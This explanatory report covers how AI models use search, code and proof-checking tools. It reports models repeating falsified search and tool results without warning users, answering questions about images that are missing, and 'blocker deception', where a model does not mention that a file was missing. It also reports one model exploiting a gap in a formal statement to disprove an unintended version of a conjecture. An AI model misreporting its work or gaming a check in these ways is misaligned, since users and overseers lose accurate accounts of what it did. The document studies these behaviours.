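The "impossible" values also included absurd numbers, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971. A number like "11" is the wrong type of answer, but an invented name like Teslan Fengrave is less absurd, because a real politician who took office after the training cutoff would be just as unfamiliar to the model.

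Repeating a search result is often right, since models search to find what their weights lack. The models repeated plausible false values more often for facts that change quickly (77%) than for facts that never change (60%), which is sensible. The test was also unusually harsh because it altered the results of every search, so a second search could not reveal the correct value. A careful person with the same search tool might also have named the wrong chancellor.

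Even on questions they had answered correctly without search, the models gave the plausible false value 56% of the time. For example, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without search, but with search several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never went into orbit. Four leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did better on a smaller set of 90 questions, but they still repeated the plausible false value 49% to 59% of the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without search.

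Users rarely got a warning when a model repeated a false value. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B repeated a plausible false value in 731 cases. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in half of them, but its final answer included a warning in only one. Muse-Glimmer-30B was the exception, with a warning in 53% of the answers that repeated a false value.

Instructions helped a little. Six models repeated the plausible false value 75.4% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 70.0% when the prompt told them to check conflicting results with further tool calls. Telling them to compare the results with what they already knew reduced the figure to 67.6%, but it also made them doubt some genuine results, and their accuracy with those fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

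### Missing images, missing files and broken tools

Sometimes the context lacks what the question is about, as when a user forgets to attach a chart or a web page fails to load. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 9% of questions about missing charts, while o3 answered 86.7%. GPT-5's training also covered broken tools, which OpenAI simulated by disabling tools or making them return error codes.

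The improvement did not last on every test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the percentage of the next two models' responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, a label that includes answering a question about a missing image.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about removed images | 87 | 9 | 34 | 54 or 89 |
| Browsing tool that returns errors | 61 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
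| Coding tasks that cannot be completed | 47 | 17 | 18 | 26 |

GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the questions about missing images when the answer format was flexible and 89% when the prompt contained a strict rule such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI attributes the difference to the model giving priority to the format, which left no room to mention the missing image. GPT-5.1 answered 34% with either format.

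The rise from 9% to 34% is less certain. OpenAI describes the later test as measuring whether the model attempted an answer at all, which may be a stricter standard than the one it applied to GPT-5. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so comparing them is safer. In ordinary conversations, however, the rate of deceptive responses fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so a model can get worse at handling missing images while becoming more honest in everyday use.

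*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, describes a similar test by the company, with 500 prompts that need a tool the model does not have and another 500 with a missing attachment or an unfilled blank.

An assistant can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five files, one of which will not open. A summary of the other four could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead a reader who assumes it covers all five. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests, its two new models failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, substantially reduced the omissions. The new models scored about the same as their predecessor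 on most other alignment tests.

### Tools that check an answer

A search tool fetches claims that people have made, and each claim is only as reliable as its source. A calculator, a program or a proof checker computes a result from what the model gives it. These tools can test an answer whether the model reached it by careful reasoning or by guessing, but each confirms only part of what makes an answer right.

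| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The result follows from the numbers entered | Whether they were the right numbers and the right operation |
| Running code | This program gives this output for this input | Whether the program does what the user meant, and what it does with other inputs |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |

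A calculator will correctly return 110 for 22 × 5 even when the dose is wrong because 22 is the dog's weight in pounds and the prescription is per kilogram.

Running code is the best way to answer some questions that look like requests for a fact. For example, a one-line program can compute the MD5 hash of "gremlin" exactly. Code is weaker evidence for a general claim. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, so a program that tried only those values would find no exceptions. But at *n* = 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Trying more cases can disprove a general claim, but it cannot prove one that covers infinitely many cases.

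A proof checker such as Lean can establish a claim about infinitely many cases because it checks the logic of each step instead of trying examples. The weak point is the translation from ordinary mathematics into the checker's language. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and Lean will correctly certify that the statement is false, although the theorem itself is unaffected. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra exploited a gap of this kind when it set a parameter to 0 and disproved an unintended version of a conjecture.

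Conventions can cause the same problem. Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as 0, so a formal statement that doesn't exclude a zero denominator may have a meaning its author never considered. Someone who wants to rely on a checked proof still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but they can skip the proof itself, which saves most of the work.

### Ignoring the check, or trusting it too much

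A check is useful only if its result reaches the model intact and the model uses it well. Yang and colleagues gave their models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then secretly changed every number in the tool's output by a factor of

*r* = 1 + *p*/100

They either multiplied or divided by *r*, and reversed the sign in half the problems. With *p* between 1 and 100, the models gave the false result 35.5% of the time. Many of them could do the arithmetic themselves. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool, but repeated the false number in 60.4% of cases when it had the tool. Wrong signs were easier to spot, and the models repeated 15% of the false results with the wrong sign, compared with 56% of those with the right sign.

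Six models repeated 40.2% of the false results when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. This difference does not measure trust alone, because the two conditions differed in other ways, and the prompt with the tool told the models to use it. Still, the models could clearly do the sums and often did not rely on their own results.

In three of the models, a probe could distinguish true from false tool output almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. As with unsolvable mathematics problems, the models contained this information, but it often did not affect their answers. The researchers tried to strengthen its effect by changing the models' internal vectors. The models then repeated fewer false results, but accuracy clearly improved in only one, and the strongest setting made all three less accurate even when the tool output was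 true.

If a model writes a program with a bug in it, the computer will run the program exactly as written and can return a precise but wrong number. An assistant can guard against this by estimating the answer first. If a user asks for 19.8 × 5.1, the result should be close to 100, so an output of 151 points to a mistake in the program.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI therefore posted results for about 9% of the problems the model was given.

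That would be a terrible record for an assistant that presented every attempt as an answer. If it gained one point for each success and lost one for each failure, it would average about −0.8 per problem. But if a checker can reject failed attempts before anyone sees them, the only penalty for a wrong guess is some wasted computing time. The threshold for answering, *L*/(1 + *L*), then falls almost to zero, so it makes sense to try problems that the model will probably not solve. Being able to check attempts this way is a large advantage of mathematics over most other subjects. It also matters less, then, that models are bad at predicting which problems they will solve.

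The advantage applies fully only where a checker has checked the proof. About 45% of the manuscripts, or about 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. For the other 400 or so, people or other models have to read the argument closely enough to find a mistake.

Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that one such mistake, a sign error, caused the withdrawals. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a formal proof checker would normally reject it, provided the code covers that step. The three withdrawals (0.4% of the total) don't give an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in one day.

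The checker has verified the logic in the manuscripts with code, but someone still has to compare the formal statements with the claims in the text. A checker also cannot determine whether a result is new, properly credits earlier work, or makes the claimed progress on a problem significant. It would accept both a breakthrough and a correct proof of a special case that specialists already knew how to handle.

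### Which tools help with which questions

The right tool depends on why the question is hard:

| Why the question is hard | Search | Calculator or code | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few texts contain the answer | Helps if a reliable page exists | Helps if the answer can be computed, like a hash | Rarely relevant |
| The facts have changed | Helps most here | Can work out an age or a deadline from the current date | Rarely relevant |
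| The question lacks a detail or has a false premise | Can expose a false premise, but cannot supply a private detail | Gives a precise answer to the wrong question if the model fills the gap | Can refute a false mathematical premise |
| Nobody knows, or people disagree | Can find out whether the question is still open and what the main positions are | Can find a counterexample or test a forecast against past data | Can certify a new proof, but cannot settle a dispute about values |

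Tools help least with questions that are missing a detail needed for the answer. If the model makes up a weight for the dog, a calculator will still produce a result. In the tests of search, the models abstained on only about a quarter of such questions.
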